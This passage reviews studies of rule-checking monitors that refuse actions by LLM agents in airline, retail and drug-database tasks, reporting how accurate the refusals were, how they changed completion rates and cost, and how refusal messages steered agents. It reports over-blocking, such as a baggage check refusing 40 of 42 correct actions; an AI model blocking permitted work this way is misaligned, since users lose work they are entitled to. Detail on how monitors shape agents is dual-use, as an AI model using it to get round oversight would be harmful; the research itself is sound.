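An incorrect rule can do more damage than a strict one. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the correct solution of the task. Their cancellation check was right all 161 times it refused an action, but 40 of the 42 actions their baggage check refused were part of the correct solution. In a separate test on eight retail tasks, where the shop's own software already refused forbidden actions, the completion rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The difference could be due to chance, but Reddy and colleagues attribute most of it to a programming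 error that blocked corrected second attempts, which the shop's software would have accepted.

In one of their airline tasks, GPT-4o mini kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. It had also failed every attempt without the checks, so the refusals prevented a wrong action but did not lead the agent to a right one.

The explanation given with a refusal may matter as much as the refusal itself. Palumbo and colleagues tested a group of GPT-4.1 agents that assess the side effects of drugs and must register before they consult a government database. Over 15 trials, the monitor refused 40 unregistered requests, each time with a message naming the tool to call to register. The agents then registered and gave the correct answer in all 15 trials, as they had without the rule. With the rule, the average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59 and cost about a fifth more. The message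 changed what the agents proposed next, which would not happen with a stationary agent. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement they report may come from such explanations, and they have not yet tested their checks with refusals that give no reason.
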